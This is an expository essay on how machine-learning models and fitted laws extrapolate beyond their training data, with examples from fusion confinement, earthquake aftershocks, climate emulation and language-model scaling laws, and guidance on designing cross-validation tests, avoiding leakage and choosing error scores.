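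Later work suggests that many "out-of-distribution" tests in materials science require little extrapolation. Kangming Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, examined tasks in which the test materials contained a chemical element, or had a crystal symmetry, that was missing from training. Many models, including simple boosted trees, did well on these tasks because most of the test materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. A missing element is often chemically similar to elements in the training data. On tasks where the test materials lay outside the covered regions, the models performed poorly, and more training data helped little or made the predictions worse.

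*BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by holding out molecules with unusual values of the property being predicted, such as an exceptionally high density. It covers more than 140 combinations of models and properties. No model did well on every property, and even the best had an average error about three times as large on the held-out molecules as on familiar ones. This is convincing evidence of a shift gap, but it doesn't show whether a short formula would have done better, because the benchmark mainly compares flexible models.

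### Predicting aftershocks

Earthquake forecasting has some of the oldest empirical laws in the earth sciences. The standard model, called ETAS (for epidemic-type aftershock sequence), combines several of them. In its simplest form, the expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

rate = μ + Σ K · e^(α(Mᵢ − M₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p

The background rate is μ. Each past earthquake i, with magnitude Mᵢ and time tᵢ, adds a term that is larger for stronger earthquakes and decays as a power of the time since the earthquake. M₀ is the smallest magnitude considered, and the other constants come from fitting. If p is 1 and c is negligible, an earthquake triggers a tenth as many aftershocks per day after ten days as it did after one.

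A neural network seemed to predict where aftershocks will occur much better than an older method. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) trained this network, which had 13,451 parameters, on the changes in stress that large earthquakes cause in the surrounding rock. They scored each method by the probability that it would rank a random location with an aftershock above a random location without one. On earthquakes that were not used in training, the network scored 0.849 and a traditional measure of stress scored 0.583.

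Mignan and Broccardo (2019) replied in *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* that a model with two fitted parameters gets essentially the same score, 0.85. This model could also use the distance from the earthquake and the average slip along the fault instead of the stresses. The network had learned little more than that aftershocks happen near large earthquakes and become rarer further away. Its original advantage came from being compared with a weak baseline.

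This was an in-distribution test, since the held-out earthquakes came from the same worldwide collection as the rest. It is good evidence that the extra parameters were unnecessary, but it doesn't show which model would do better for an earthquake larger than any in the collection.

More recent networks have been compared with ETAS itself, with mixed results. In *Using Deep Learning for Flexible and Scalable Earthquake Forecasting* (2023), Dascher-Cousineau and colleagues reported that their network forecast the timing of earthquakes better than ETAS when trained on more than about 10,000 earthquakes. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) then compared several other networks with ETAS on earthquake catalogues from California, training on earlier years and testing on later ones. None of them outperformed ETAS. Testing on later years is closer to how a forecaster would use these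 models, but later earthquakes in the same region are usually similar to earlier ones, so this too is a fairly mild form of extrapolation.

### What decides the winner

The effects of noise and the amount of data can be put into one rough formula. For an emulator trained on the average of n climate simulations,

squared error = bias² + V/n

where V measures how strongly natural fluctuations in a single simulation disturb the fit. A linear method usually has the larger bias and a network the larger V. Their errors are equal when

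n = (V_network − V_linear) / (bias²_linear − bias²_network)

For precipitation, Lütjens and colleagues found this point at about six simulations. If the natural fluctuations were twice as large, both values of V would be about four times as large, and the network would need about 24 simulations to match the straight line. For temperature, the straight line is so nearly correct that the network didn't match it even with 50 simulations.

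More data from the old range reduces only V/n, and the bias can be very different in a new range. Sun and colleagues' control version, trained on a quarter less data, forecast strong cyclones about as well as the version trained on all of it. A third version had as much data as the control but no strong cyclones, and it failed to forecast them. Similarly, a longer record of moderate floods probably wouldn't have enabled the Swiss network to predict how a catchment responds when the ground is saturated.

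A formula can also fail when the relationship it assumes no longer holds. Linear pattern scaling should work for a somewhat warmer world if local changes stay proportional to global warming, but it may fail when warming reverses. A product of powers fitted to fish measurements should work for a larger fish of the same shape, but not for one with a different shape, such as an eel.

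## Combining physical structure with flexible models

Designers can supplement what a flexible model learns from data. They can start the model from a fitted law, choose inputs that behave similarly in new conditions, or rule out predictions known to be impossible. They can also use a learning algorithm to find a better short law, and then use only the law. Each method adds an assumption, and predictions outside the data depend heavily on whether that assumption still holds there.

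### Learning what a law leaves out

The residual models of fusion confinement used a network to correct a power law. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, applied the same idea to language models. The Chinchilla law leaves out many choices that affect a model's loss, such as the learning rate and the optimizer, which is the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Zhang, Wen and Ma took an existing language model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it further to read a run's full list of settings and predict

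correction = measured loss − loss predicted by the Chinchilla law

The final prediction is the law's prediction plus this correction. They call the method a neural configuration-to-performance law, or NCPL.

The data came from two public collections of training runs, Marin and StepLaw. The optimizer and many other settings vary in Marin, while in StepLaw only the learning rate and batch size vary among runs with the same model size and amount of text. NCPL was trained on runs of models with fewer than 430 million parameters. The out-of-distribution test used 1,109 runs of larger models, with up to about 1.2 billion parameters and up to ten times the computation of any run in the training set. The table gives the average absolute error in the loss.

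| Method | Marin, in-distribution | Marin, larger models | StepLaw, in-distribution | StepLaw, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCPL | **0.0109** | **0.0168** | 0.0097 | **0.0223** |
| Same network, predicting the loss directly | 0.0133 | 0.1503 | 0.0208 | 0.0988 |
| XGBoost | 0.0188 | 0.0325 | **0.0095** | 0.0246 |
| Chinchilla law | 0.0566 | 0.0240 | 0.0704 | 0.0440 |
| Chinchilla law for each optimizer | 0.0416 | 0.0211 | – | – |

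When the network predicted the loss directly instead of starting from the law, its error on larger models was nine times as large on Marin and more than four times as large on StepLaw. It still ranked the larger Marin runs about as well as NCPL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for both. The network had apparently learned which settings work better but not how far the loss falls as models grow, which the law supplies.

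NCPL's error on larger models was 30% lower than the Chinchilla law's on Marin and 49% lower on StepLaw. This doesn't mean that a network extrapolates better than a formula, because NCPL used extra settings that the Chinchilla law doesn't take as inputs. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the law only to the best run at each combination of size and data, so it predicts the results of well-tuned runs, but the test included poorly tuned runs too.

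XGBoost, the tree method, also received the extra settings. On StepLaw it achieved about 90% of NCPL's improvement over the law, so most of the gain came from the extra settings. A much smaller network, trained from scratch, did slightly better than the main version. On Marin, where many more settings vary, XGBoost was less accurate than the Chinchilla law on larger models, and the large pretrained network seemed to help. But fitting a separate Chinchilla law for each optimizer achieved 40% of the improvement without any network.

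Zhang and colleagues don't say whether XGBoost predicted the loss or the correction. It probably predicted the correction, because trees can't predict a loss below the lowest in their training data, and XGBoost's errors were far smaller than those of the network that predicted the loss directly. A Chinchilla law with a few added terms for the learning rate and batch size would have been a useful comparison on StepLaw. A pair of simple power laws did about as well as NCPL at the narrower task of choosing those two settings.

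NCPL also can't predict that a run will fail, because Zhang and colleagues removed unstable runs from the data, along with any run whose loss was more than 0.3 above the lowest for its model size and amount of text.

### Errors in the starting law

A residual model learns only the errors its starting law makes within the data, so it inherits the law's extrapolation errors. In the four-point example, the fitted power law is off by at most about 1.5% at the measured points. A tree trained on those errors would lower the prediction by 1.4% for large x. At x = 1,000, where the true value is 48, this changes the prediction from 651 to 642.

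Something similar happened with the largest StepLaw models, which had 1.07 billion parameters. The Chinchilla law predicted too high a loss for them, and NCPL's correction often raised the prediction further. These models needed a negative correction, but most corrections in the training data would have been positive, because the law described the best runs and most runs had a higher loss. NCPL also tended to recommend learning rates that were too high for the larger models, possibly because smaller models use higher rates.

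Starting with a better law might help. The Chinchilla law, for example, assumes that the benefits of model size and data don't interact, but Videau and colleagues found that they do. However, a correction can't fix a law that no longer applies at all, as the residual models' failure on spherical tokamaks showed.

### Choosing inputs that carry over

Changing the inputs can make new cases resemble old ones. Rodríguez-Arelis and Welch (2023), in *Data-Adaptive Dimensional Analysis for Accurate Interpolation and Extrapolation in Computer Experiments*, illustrate this with right-angled triangles. Suppose a model learns to predict the longest side, y, from the two shorter sides, x₁ and x₂, using triangles a few centimetres across. Predicting y for a triangle several kilometres across is then an extreme extrapolation. However, dividing by x₁ gives

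y/x₁ = √(1 + (x₂/x₁)²)

The only input is now the ratio x₂/x₁, which is 0.6 whether a triangle's short sides are 5 and 3 centimetres or 5 and 3 kilometres. A model that has learned this relation from small triangles therefore only needs to interpolate for large ones.

The Buckingham theorem gives the number of dimensionless variables that are enough, but not which ones to use. Rodríguez-Arelis and Welch showed how much this choice matters by training a Gaussian process to predict the position of a falling object from its starting height, its starting speed, the elapsed time and the strength of gravity. In the test, all four inputs were above their training ranges. Gravity, for example, ranged from the Moon's to the Earth's in training and from Saturn's to Jupiter's in the test.

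With the raw inputs, the model interpolated well but extrapolated poorly. When the variables were made dimensionless using the starting height and the time, the model had almost no predictive power, even within the training ranges. When they were made dimensionless using gravity and the time instead, it predicted almost perfectly in both interpolation and extrapolation.

Both dimensionless versions bring the test cases almost entirely within the training range, so range alone doesn't explain the difference. Gravity and time largely determine where the object ends up, so dividing by them removes most of the variation the model would otherwise have to learn. The starting height has little effect, so dividing by it adds variation. Rodríguez-Arelis and Welch therefore recommend using the training data to find the most influential inputs before choosing the dimensionless variables.

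Their second example, water flowing through a borehole, shows that good dimensionless inputs can help even when some extrapolation remains. Four of the eight original inputs were outside their training ranges. With 80 training cases, the model's error was 0.032% of the error from always guessing the training average, compared with about 1% or worse for raw inputs and for a different set of dimensionless inputs from an earlier study. For roughly three-quarters of the test cases, the ratio of water height to borehole radius was still below its training range. The method worked because the flow is nearly proportional to the square of the borehole's radius, so dividing by that square removes most of the radius's effect.

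The falling object and the borehole are favourable examples because their outcomes come from exact formulas and their lists of inputs are complete. The same approach can combine data from different machines. *Using Buckingham's π Theorem for Multi-System Learning Transfer* (2023) pooled data from three vehicles in one database, and models with dimensionless inputs learned faster than a model with the original measurements.

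### A warmer climate

The cells in a climate model are roughly 100 kilometres wide, too wide to represent individual clouds. A network can learn from finer simulations how clouds and other small processes heat and moisten the air in each cell. The network then has to work in a climate warmer than any in its training data.

In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) trained networks on a simulated ocean-covered planet 4 °C colder than a reference climate similar to today's, and tested them on a version 4 °C warmer than the reference. One input was the amount of water vapour in each kilogram of air. The maximum that air can hold rises almost exponentially with temperature, so the warm planet has values far above any in the training data. Dividing the amount of vapour by that maximum gives the relative humidity, which is mostly between 0 and 1 in any climate.

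Beucler and colleagues also replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a rising plume of air, and adjusted the heat carried by evaporation for how far the air near the surface is from saturation. They wanted inputs whose distributions change little between climates, which making a variable dimensionless doesn't guarantee. Their inputs aren't all dimensionless, since buoyancy has units.

The table gives the mean squared error of models trained on the cold ocean planet. The last column is for a planet that is equally cold but has continents.

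| Model | Cold ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | Cold planet with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Network, new inputs | **169** | **422** | 297 |
| Network, new inputs and regularisation | 198 | 483 | **224** |

With the original inputs, the network had a lower error than linear regression in the cold climate but almost three times the error of linear regression in the warm one. The new inputs cut the network's error in the warm climate by about 80%, to well below that of linear regression. With these inputs, the network's error still rose from 169 in the cold climate to 422 in the warm one. A network trained directly on the warm climate had an error of 362 there, so about three-quarters of the increase arose because the warm climate is harder to predict.

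The new inputs were less successful on the planet with continents, where the network did worse than linear regression. Over land, evaporation doesn't follow the air's capacity for moisture as closely as it does over the sea, so one of the three new inputs carries over less well. Regularisation, here a set of standard precautions against overfitting, reduced the network's error from 297 to 224, slightly below that of linear regression. But regularisation can't replace well-chosen inputs. With the original inputs, it raised the network's error on the warm planet from 2,167 to 3,225.

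Beucler and colleagues ranked possible inputs by how well they worked in the reference climate, not the warmest one, so the warm test is fairly convincing. However, that test scored individual predictions made from conditions that the finer simulation supplied. In a working climate model, the network's errors would affect the conditions it receives next, and the test doesn't show whether those errors would build up.

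Finding such inputs requires physical knowledge that may not exist for other problems. *CERA* (2025) describes a network that learns them from examples instead. The network needs temperatures and humidities from the warmer climate, but not data on how small processes heat or moisten the air there. Simulations can provide these temperatures and humidities, but observations can't, because the warmer climate hasn't occurred yet.

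### A better rule for the density limit

The power from fusion grows with the square of the plasma's density, so designers want the density to be as high as possible. If it is too high, the edge of the plasma cools suddenly, and the plasma either loses much of its heat or becomes unstable. Since 1988, engineers have usually estimated this density limit with an empirical formula called the Greenwald limit:

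n_G = I / (πa²)

Here n_G is the maximum average density in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, I is the plasma current in millions of amperes, and a is the plasma's minor radius in metres.

Maris, Rea and colleagues (2026), in *Collisionality scaling of the tokamak density limit*, used machine learning to look for a more accurate rule. Their database covers five tokamaks, with 325 cases of the density limit and 4,359 stable experiments. They trained a linear classifier on the logarithms of dimensionless variables. A linear boundary in the logarithms is a power law in the original variables, so the result is a short formula that physicists can compare with theory.

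The classifier's first variable was the collisionality ν, which measures how often particles near the plasma's edge collide as they travel around the machine. It was followed by β, the plasma's pressure near the edge divided by the pressure of the magnetic field, and the safety factor q. Adding more variables did not improve the classifier further. Theorists had already proposed that heat loss increases sharply when the product νβq passes a threshold, so Maris and colleagues also tested this simple product.

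They scored each rule by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. The AUC equals the probability that the rule gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case of the density limit than to a randomly chosen stable experiment. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Rule | AUC | False alarms at 95% detection | False alarms at 90% detection |
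|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald limit | 0.918 | 27.0% | 22.2% |
| Product νβq | **0.965** | **16.6%** | **8.6%** |

The classifier's own formula with the same three variables had an AUC of 0.962, so fitting the exponents did not improve on the theoretical product. Refitting the exponents in the Greenwald limit didn't help either, and adding the heating power raised its AUC only to 0.922. The improvement therefore came mainly from using different variables, which machine learning helped to identify.

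### Two predictions for ITER

The Greenwald limit and the new rule give very different pictures of ITER. Its planned density is 85% of the Greenwald limit, a level at which existing machines have run into trouble. By the new rule, ITER is far from the danger zone. The difference comes from temperature, which the Greenwald limit leaves out. If the plasma's size and shape stay the same, then

νβq ∝ (n/n_G)² / T

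where n and T are the density and temperature near the plasma's edge. At four times the edge temperature, the plasma can reach twice the density before it crosses the same threshold. Maris and colleagues assume that ITER's edge will reach about 6 kiloelectronvolts, or roughly 70 million °C.

The new prediction therefore depends on a prediction of ITER's edge temperature, and Mukhovatov and colleagues found that estimates of that temperature vary widely. If it were a tenth as high at the same density, νβq would be ten times as large.

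The tests of the new rule also give little evidence of how it would perform on a new machine. Maris and colleagues split the data into five parts, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. All five tokamaks could contribute to both training and testing. The scores therefore show how well the rules work for new experiments on the same tokamaks, and the error bars of about ±0.01 on the AUC describe only how much the results varied between parts.

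The AUC gives some indirect support for a common threshold across all the tokamaks, because large differences between machines would tend to lower it. But a machine that supplied few of the experiments could have quite a different threshold without much effect on the overall AUC. A more direct test would set the alarm threshold using four machines, count the missed limits and false alarms on the fifth, and repeat this for each machine. Even this would not test the threshold on a machine of ITER's size, because the largest tokamak in the data has a major radius of about 2.9 metres, less than half of ITER's.

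A related rule has some support from a tokamak that was not used to fit it. In *First-principles density limit scaling in tokamaks based on edge turbulent transport*, Giacomin, Pau and colleagues (2022) derived a formula from a theory of turbulence and fitted only one constant, using data from three tokamaks. For a fourth machine, Alcator C-Mod, the formula predicted a limit of 5 × 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre. This agrees with the highest density C-Mod had reached and is about half the Greenwald limit there. But for ITER, the formula gives 2.5 × 10²⁰, about twice the Greenwald limit of 1.2 × 10²⁰.

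The C-Mod result is encouraging because a rule that raised every limit would have failed there. Still, it is a single comparison with one machine's maximum density, and the formula is for plasmas without the insulating edge layer that ITER plans to use. ITER would need such a limit if it lost that layer by accident. The formula also depends strongly on the power crossing the plasma's edge, which would be about 50 megawatts in ITER but was at most 9 megawatts in the data. SPARC probably won't show whether the formula is better than the Greenwald limit, since the two differ by only about 2% there.

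### Formulas with built-in constraints

Symbolic regression searches for the form of a formula as well as its constants. Many programs do this by generating random formulas, keeping those that fit best, and combining or altering them to make new ones. PySR works this way. It did very well on exact mathematical rules but was unstable on fusion data.

A short formula makes it easy to see what it predicts outside the data. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that researchers often confuse this simplicity with understanding the mechanism. The power law in the four-point example is easy to evaluate at x = 1,000, but its prediction there is almost 14 times too high.

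The search can also return formulas that look very different but make similar predictions. For one problem in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025), one program returned the constant 2, another a sum of two valley-shaped curves that each level off at 1, and a third 2 minus two fractions. All three give values at or near 2 when both inputs are large, so comparing their predictions is more informative than comparing the formulas.

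Researchers can restrict the search with known facts, for example that the outcome is never negative or always rises with a certain input. Haider, de Franca and colleagues (2021), in *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models*, tested such constraints on 16 problems with known answers. They trained models on the middle of each input range and tested them near its edges, with different amounts of random noise in the training data.

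To check a formula, the programs calculated the lowest and highest values that it and its slopes could take over the whole input range. This method never accepts a formula that breaks a constraint, but it can reject one that satisfies them all. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, the method calculates that x − x lies between −1 and 1, because it treats the two appearances of x as unrelated.

The effect of the constraints varied widely between problems. With 30% noise, they reduced the basic program's squared error on the Pagie problem from 377% of the variance of the test outcomes to 9% (R² rose from −2.8 to 0.91). On the Kotanchek problem, they increased the error from 96% to 288% (R² fell from 0.04 to −1.9). Without noise, the best constrained method did worse than the best unconstrained one on 12 of the 16 problems and tied on the other 4. Haider and colleagues concluded that there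 was no convincing evidence that constraints generally improve extrapolation.

On Kotanchek, all four constrained versions of the program had identical median errors, so they had probably returned the same very simple formula. A constant would satisfy every constraint about rising or falling, because these constraints allow a slope of zero. If the checking method rejects most of the good formulas, a constant may be the best one left.

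Another approach is to add artificial data where real data are sparse. In *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues (2025) generated such data from one model's predictions and used them to train another. On one dataset, artificial data from a symbolic formula increased a neural network's error by 73% but reduced a random forest's by 13%. Mixed results are unsurprising because the artificial points reflect the first model's assumptions and add no new measurements.

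Knowing a real limit can be much more useful, though it may not be enough. If y in the four-point example were known never to exceed 50, capping the power law at 50 would bring its prediction at x = 1,000 from 651 to within about 5% of the true value. Knowing only that y never falls as x rises would not change the power law, which already satisfies that constraint. The single tree, which predicts 6.9, and the tanh unit, which predicts 13, satisfy both constraints, but their predictions are still far too low.

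## Designing a test for predictions outside the data

Physical inputs, constraints and fitted laws improve extrapolation only if their assumptions still hold in the new conditions, which nobody can check directly before those conditions exist. Researchers can instead set aside part of the existing data, predict it from the rest and measure the errors. This test is informative only if it resembles the real prediction. The steps below are in order because making an early choice after seeing a later result is a common way to spoil such a test.

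1. Write down the prediction that someone intends to use and how far its inputs lie from the data. A model may be good enough for a machine 20% larger than any in the data and useless for one twice as large.
2. Choose held-out groups that lie about as far from the remaining data, in the same direction. The error at one distance is a poor guide to the error at another.
3. Fix the models, the settings to try and the error measure before fitting anything. Otherwise it is easy to drift towards the measure by which a favoured model wins.
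4. Choose each model's settings on an inner edge of the training data, meaning the training cases nearest to the held-out group, as Wang and colleagues did. Random validation cases favour settings that suit familiar conditions, and choosing settings on the held-out group would make it part of the training.
5. Include a constant, the best simple law and a properly tuned flexible model as baselines. The constant shows how much there is to predict. The other two prevent an easy win over a weak opponent, like that of the aftershock network.
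6. Repeat the whole pipeline with new random choices, because one lucky run can make an unstable model look reliable.
7. Report every held-out group separately. A good average can hide a complete failure on the one group that resembles the intended use.
8. Where possible, publish the predictions before anyone knows the outcome. No other step fully rules out adjustments in hindsight, including unconscious ones.

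### Matching the distance

When a single input matters most, a ratio describes the distance well enough. ITER's radius will be about twice that of the largest existing machines. An analyst could imitate this step with the fusion database by training on machines with radii up to about 1.7 metres, which include ASDEX Upgrade and DIII-D, and testing on JET, JT-60U and the American tokamak TFTR. By Wang and colleagues' counts, this leaves 4,343 of the 7,546 records for training and 3,203 for testing, of which 3,101 come from JET.

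A test like this may exaggerate the final model's error, because the model under test is trained without JET data, while the model that predicts ITER will be trained with it. The test may also understate the error if something changes in plasmas larger than JET's. Even so, it is much closer to the real problem than a test that leaves most of JET in the training data.

With several inputs, the analyst can compare the distances from each training case to its nearest neighbour in the training data with the distances from each intended prediction to its nearest training case. Suppose the first set of distances is 1, 1, 2 and 2, and the second is 1, 5, 10 and 12. The sorted values differ by 0, 4, 8 and 10, and the average difference, 5.5, is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental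 Modelling*, use this distance to measure how much extrapolation a map requires. They treat interpolation and extrapolation as two ends of a continuum, since predicting within a large gap between clusters of measurements can be as hard as predicting in a new region.

### Five ways to split the data

| Split | What a good result shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The model works for new cases from the same groups | Close relatives of the test cases remain in training |
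| Leave one group out | The model transfers to a new machine, site or family | The group may lie well inside the range of the others |
| Leave one cluster out | The model transfers to an unfamiliar type of case | The result depends on how an algorithm draws the clusters |
| Forward in time | The method would have worked with the knowledge of the day | The next case may be no further out than the last |
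| Above a threshold | The model can go beyond the data in a known direction | The test group may come from a single machine |

Random splits are the usual choice, and they measure performance on cases similar to the training data. Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that when a grid of language-model runs is split randomly, every test run has training runs with both lower and higher values of each input.

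In 2018, the materials scientist Bryce Meredig and colleagues proposed leaving out whole clusters of data, using the search for new superconductors as an example. Many known superconductors are slight variations of one another, so a random split puts near-copies of the test materials in the training data. Someone hoping to discover a new family needs to know how well the model predicts without those near-copies. An algorithm therefore groups materials with similar inputs into clusters, and each cluster takes a turn as the test set. This is useful when the data have no natural groups, but predicting a cluster that lies in the middle of the others is closer to interpolation.

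Butt and colleagues split their data by date, predicting each tokamak from its predecessors. This kind of split includes changes that nobody would have thought to simulate, such as the switch to metal walls. But later machines aren't always larger, so the average over a historical sequence can include many easy predictions.

Splitting the data at a threshold most closely imitates extrapolation in a chosen direction. The threshold should apply to an input, not to the outcome. Suppose many experiments have a true confinement time of 1 second, with measurement errors of about 10%, and the test group contains those that measured above 1.1 seconds. Their average measurement is about 1.15 seconds, only because of the errors. A perfect model predicts 1 second for all of them, so it appears to be 13% too low. Butt and colleagues trained on poorer confinement and tested on better, so their percentile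 test has this problem to some degree.

Cases beyond a threshold aren't always harder to predict. On one set of language-model runs, many of which reused the same text, Bryant and Liu found that the Chinchilla law had a typical error of 0.208 in the logarithm of the loss when they fitted it to all the runs. When they held out the tenth of runs that used the most compute, the error on those runs was only 0.093. The law presumably fits some of the runs that used less compute very badly. Without the error for all the runs, the 0.093 could look like evidence of an unusually good law.

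### Can a test be too pessimistic?

Ecologists have argued about these choices for years, because their measurements often fall into groups of similar ones. Two forest plots a kilometre apart usually have similar soil, weather and trees, so data from one makes the other much easier to predict. Blocked cross-validation holds out whole groups, such as regions, individual animals or families of species.

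Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) make the case for holding out whole groups of data in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*. In one example, they used satellite tracking to model which places 43 elk in Canada preferred. The model seemed excellent when they split the recorded positions at random, but its performance was notably lower and varied much more when they held out whole animals. Separating the animals' home ranges as well made no further difference, so the individual elk was the independent unit in these data. A tokamak plays a similar role in the fusion database.

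Random splits can also favour models that are too complex. Roberts and colleagues simulated 50 related species whose body mass depended on latitude through a curve with three constants, then used different methods to choose among eight curves of increasing complexity. The methods that ignored how the species were related, including random cross-validation, chose the right curve in only 12% to 18% of simulations and usually chose one that was too complex. Blocked cross-validation did much better. A random split may therefore favour a flexible model over a short law, as well as making both look too good.

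Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, objected that blocking can greatly overestimate a map's error. They treated a published map of forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate any model's real error. They then drew 500 samples of 500 map cells, trained a random forest on each, and compared its real error with several estimates. When the sampled cells were spread over the whole area, random cross-validation was nearly unbiased. Two spatial methods, which kept test cells far from training cells, overestimated the error. The one that excluded all training cells within 350 kilometres of the test cell overestimated it severely.

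Wadoux and colleagues found that spatial cross-validation overestimated a map's errors, because it only tested predictions for places without a sampled cell nearby, and most places on the map had one. They also found that random cross-validation was too optimistic when the samples were clustered. They recommend checking the map at randomly chosen locations instead, which gives an unbiased estimate of its accuracy without any assumption about spatial patterns.

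Linnenbrink and colleagues reply that a model should be tested under the conditions in which it will be used. They extended the same Amazon experiment to other sampling patterns, including one in which the model has to predict an entirely new region. Random splits put the test points closer to the training data than the locations the model had to predict, except when the samples were spread at random. The test points were too far away with spatial blocks, unless the model had to predict a new region. Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore recommend methods that choose the split so that the distances from the test points to the training data match those from the prediction locations.

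The choice of test can change how accurate a model appears. Linnenbrink and colleagues cite a map of forest biomass in central Africa whose R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the test, and a global map of soil worms whose R² was 0.46 with a random split and 0.19 with a spatial one.

The reply seems right. The objection applies to problems like the one Wadoux and colleagues studied, estimating the accuracy of a map of existing places, where someone could take a random sample. Nobody can draw a random sample of future reactors. If a planned reactor is twice the size of any other, a test on machines with close neighbours in the training data is unsuitable. Holding out spherical tokamaks is also unsuitable if the new machine is a conventional one. Matching is limited too, because a split can only reproduce distances that exist in the data. For a large enough step, no split is pessimistic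 enough.

### How many independent tests?

The fusion database has 7,546 records but only 18 machines. Suppose a model's error for a record, in the logarithm of the confinement time, has two parts: one shared by every record from the same machine, with standard deviation s, and one specific to the record, with standard deviation r. With G machines and n records in equal shares, the average error has a standard error of

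√(s²/G + r²/n)

If s and r are both 0.10, this is 0.024 for 18 machines and 7,546 records. Treating every record as independent gives 0.0016, which is about 15 times too small. Doubling the number of records from the same machines barely changes the result, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first term.

The records are also unevenly divided among the machines. JET supplied 41% of them and ASDEX Upgrade 28%, while six machines supplied fewer than 20 records each. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares, the usual measure of such an imbalance, gives 3.8, so an average over all the records is about as uncertain as an average over four equally represented machines. Averaging within each machine and then across machines gives every machine the same weight, but the machines with very few records will have noisy averages.

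These data can provide at most eighteen independent tests of transfer, and probably fewer. PBX-M, for example, was a rebuilt version of PDX, and both are in the database. A single threshold test may provide only one independent test. For instance, all 755 records in the high-current test of Wang and colleagues came from JET.

Testing on only a few held-out groups rarely settles which of two models is better. If two models are equally good and each group is like a coin toss, one of them will win at least five groups out of six about 22% of the time. The same caution applies to repeated training. Wang and colleagues note that the spread over their ten repetitions measures how sensitive the results are to random choices in training, not how much they would vary with a different set of machines.

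### Why R² misleads on a narrow group

R² can be written in terms of the RMSE:

R² = 1 − (RMSE / spread)²

where the spread is the standard deviation of the test outcomes. On randomly chosen fusion records, the power law of Wang and colleagues had an RMSE of 0.053 seconds and an R² of 0.92, which implies a spread of about 0.19 seconds. The table shows what R² would be with exactly the same RMSE in groups with less variation.

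| Spread of confinement times in the test group | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 s | 0.053 s | 0.92 |
| 0.10 s | 0.053 s | 0.72 |
| 0.053 s | 0.053 s | 0 |
| 0.03 s | 0.053 s | −2.1 |

R² compares the model with the average outcome of the test group, which nobody could have used as a forecast because it isn't known in advance. For a related reason, Videau and colleagues report R² only inside the range of their language-model runs. Their test sets beyond that range contain few runs, and the outcomes vary little.

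A fairer score compares the model with a rival that uses only the training data:

skill = 1 − (model's RMSE / rival's RMSE)²

Suppose the held-out machine has confinement times around 0.60 seconds with a spread of 0.03, and the training average is 0.15 seconds. A model with an RMSE of 0.053 seconds then has an R² of −2.1, which compares it with the held-out machine's own mean. Its skill is 0.99 against a constant forecast of the training average, which has an RMSE of 0.45 seconds. If a simple power law has an RMSE of 0.040 seconds, the model's skill against the law is −0.76. This last comparison matters most to someone choosing between the model and the law, but a table of each model's error in seconds or per cent allows readers to make every comparison.

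It also helps to report the average error, with its sign, separately from the scatter around it. A model that predicts 20% too high for every record from a new machine has a different problem from one whose predictions are right on average but scatter by 20%, yet both can have the same RMSE.

### Leakage

Leakage means that information about the test cases reaches the model before the test. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed the problem in 2023 and found it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They looked closely at civil war prediction, where complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models were not meaningfully better.

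Selecting a formula on all the data before testing it is a form of leakage that is easy to miss. Butt and colleagues selected the inputs of their short laws this way. Suppose someone tries 100 formulas that all have a true error of 20% on new machines. With few test machines, the measured errors might scatter around 20% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If these deviations are independent, the best of the 100 will appear to have an error of about 12.5%. Similar formulas make similar errors, so the real effect would usually be smaller, but the winner would still look better than it is. Repeating the whole search within the training data of each split removes this bias and also shows whether the winning formula changes from split to split.

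Linnenbrink and colleagues warn of the same problem when a single round of cross-validation both chooses a model's settings and gives its final score. This is tempting for researchers with small datasets, because a separate test set uses up scarce cases. Using an inner round of splits to choose the settings and an outer round to calculate the score avoids the leak but takes more computation.

Training data closely related to the test cases can also leak information about them. Developers often publish several versions of one language model, each adjusted for a different purpose, and their benchmark scores tend to be similar. To predict the scores of one such version of Llama 3, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) excluded from the training data the original model of the same size and all models derived from it. Removing only the version under test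 would have left near-copies in the data.

Some uses of the test data do not cause leakage. Wang and colleagues used the inputs of the full database to decide which records had unusual combinations and belonged in the test group. They did not use confinement times, so this choice gave the model no information about the answers. The averages and spreads used to rescale the inputs do become part of the model, and Wang and colleagues calculated those from the training records only.

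No split of the data can prevent leakage from what researchers already know. Anyone who has read earlier work on the fusion database knows which kinds of model fail on Alcator C-Mod, and may choose a model accordingly. Only a new machine, or a forecast made public before the measurements, provides a test free of this knowledge.

### Intervals that survive a shift

A useful forecast needs an interval as well as a single number. Bryant and Liu explain why one common method, the bootstrap, gives intervals that are too narrow. It refits the law to many random resamples of the data and reports the spread of the predictions. That spread reflects how much the fitted curve varies, but it leaves out the scatter of new measurements and any error in the law's form. With more data, the interval keeps shrinking even if the form is wrong.

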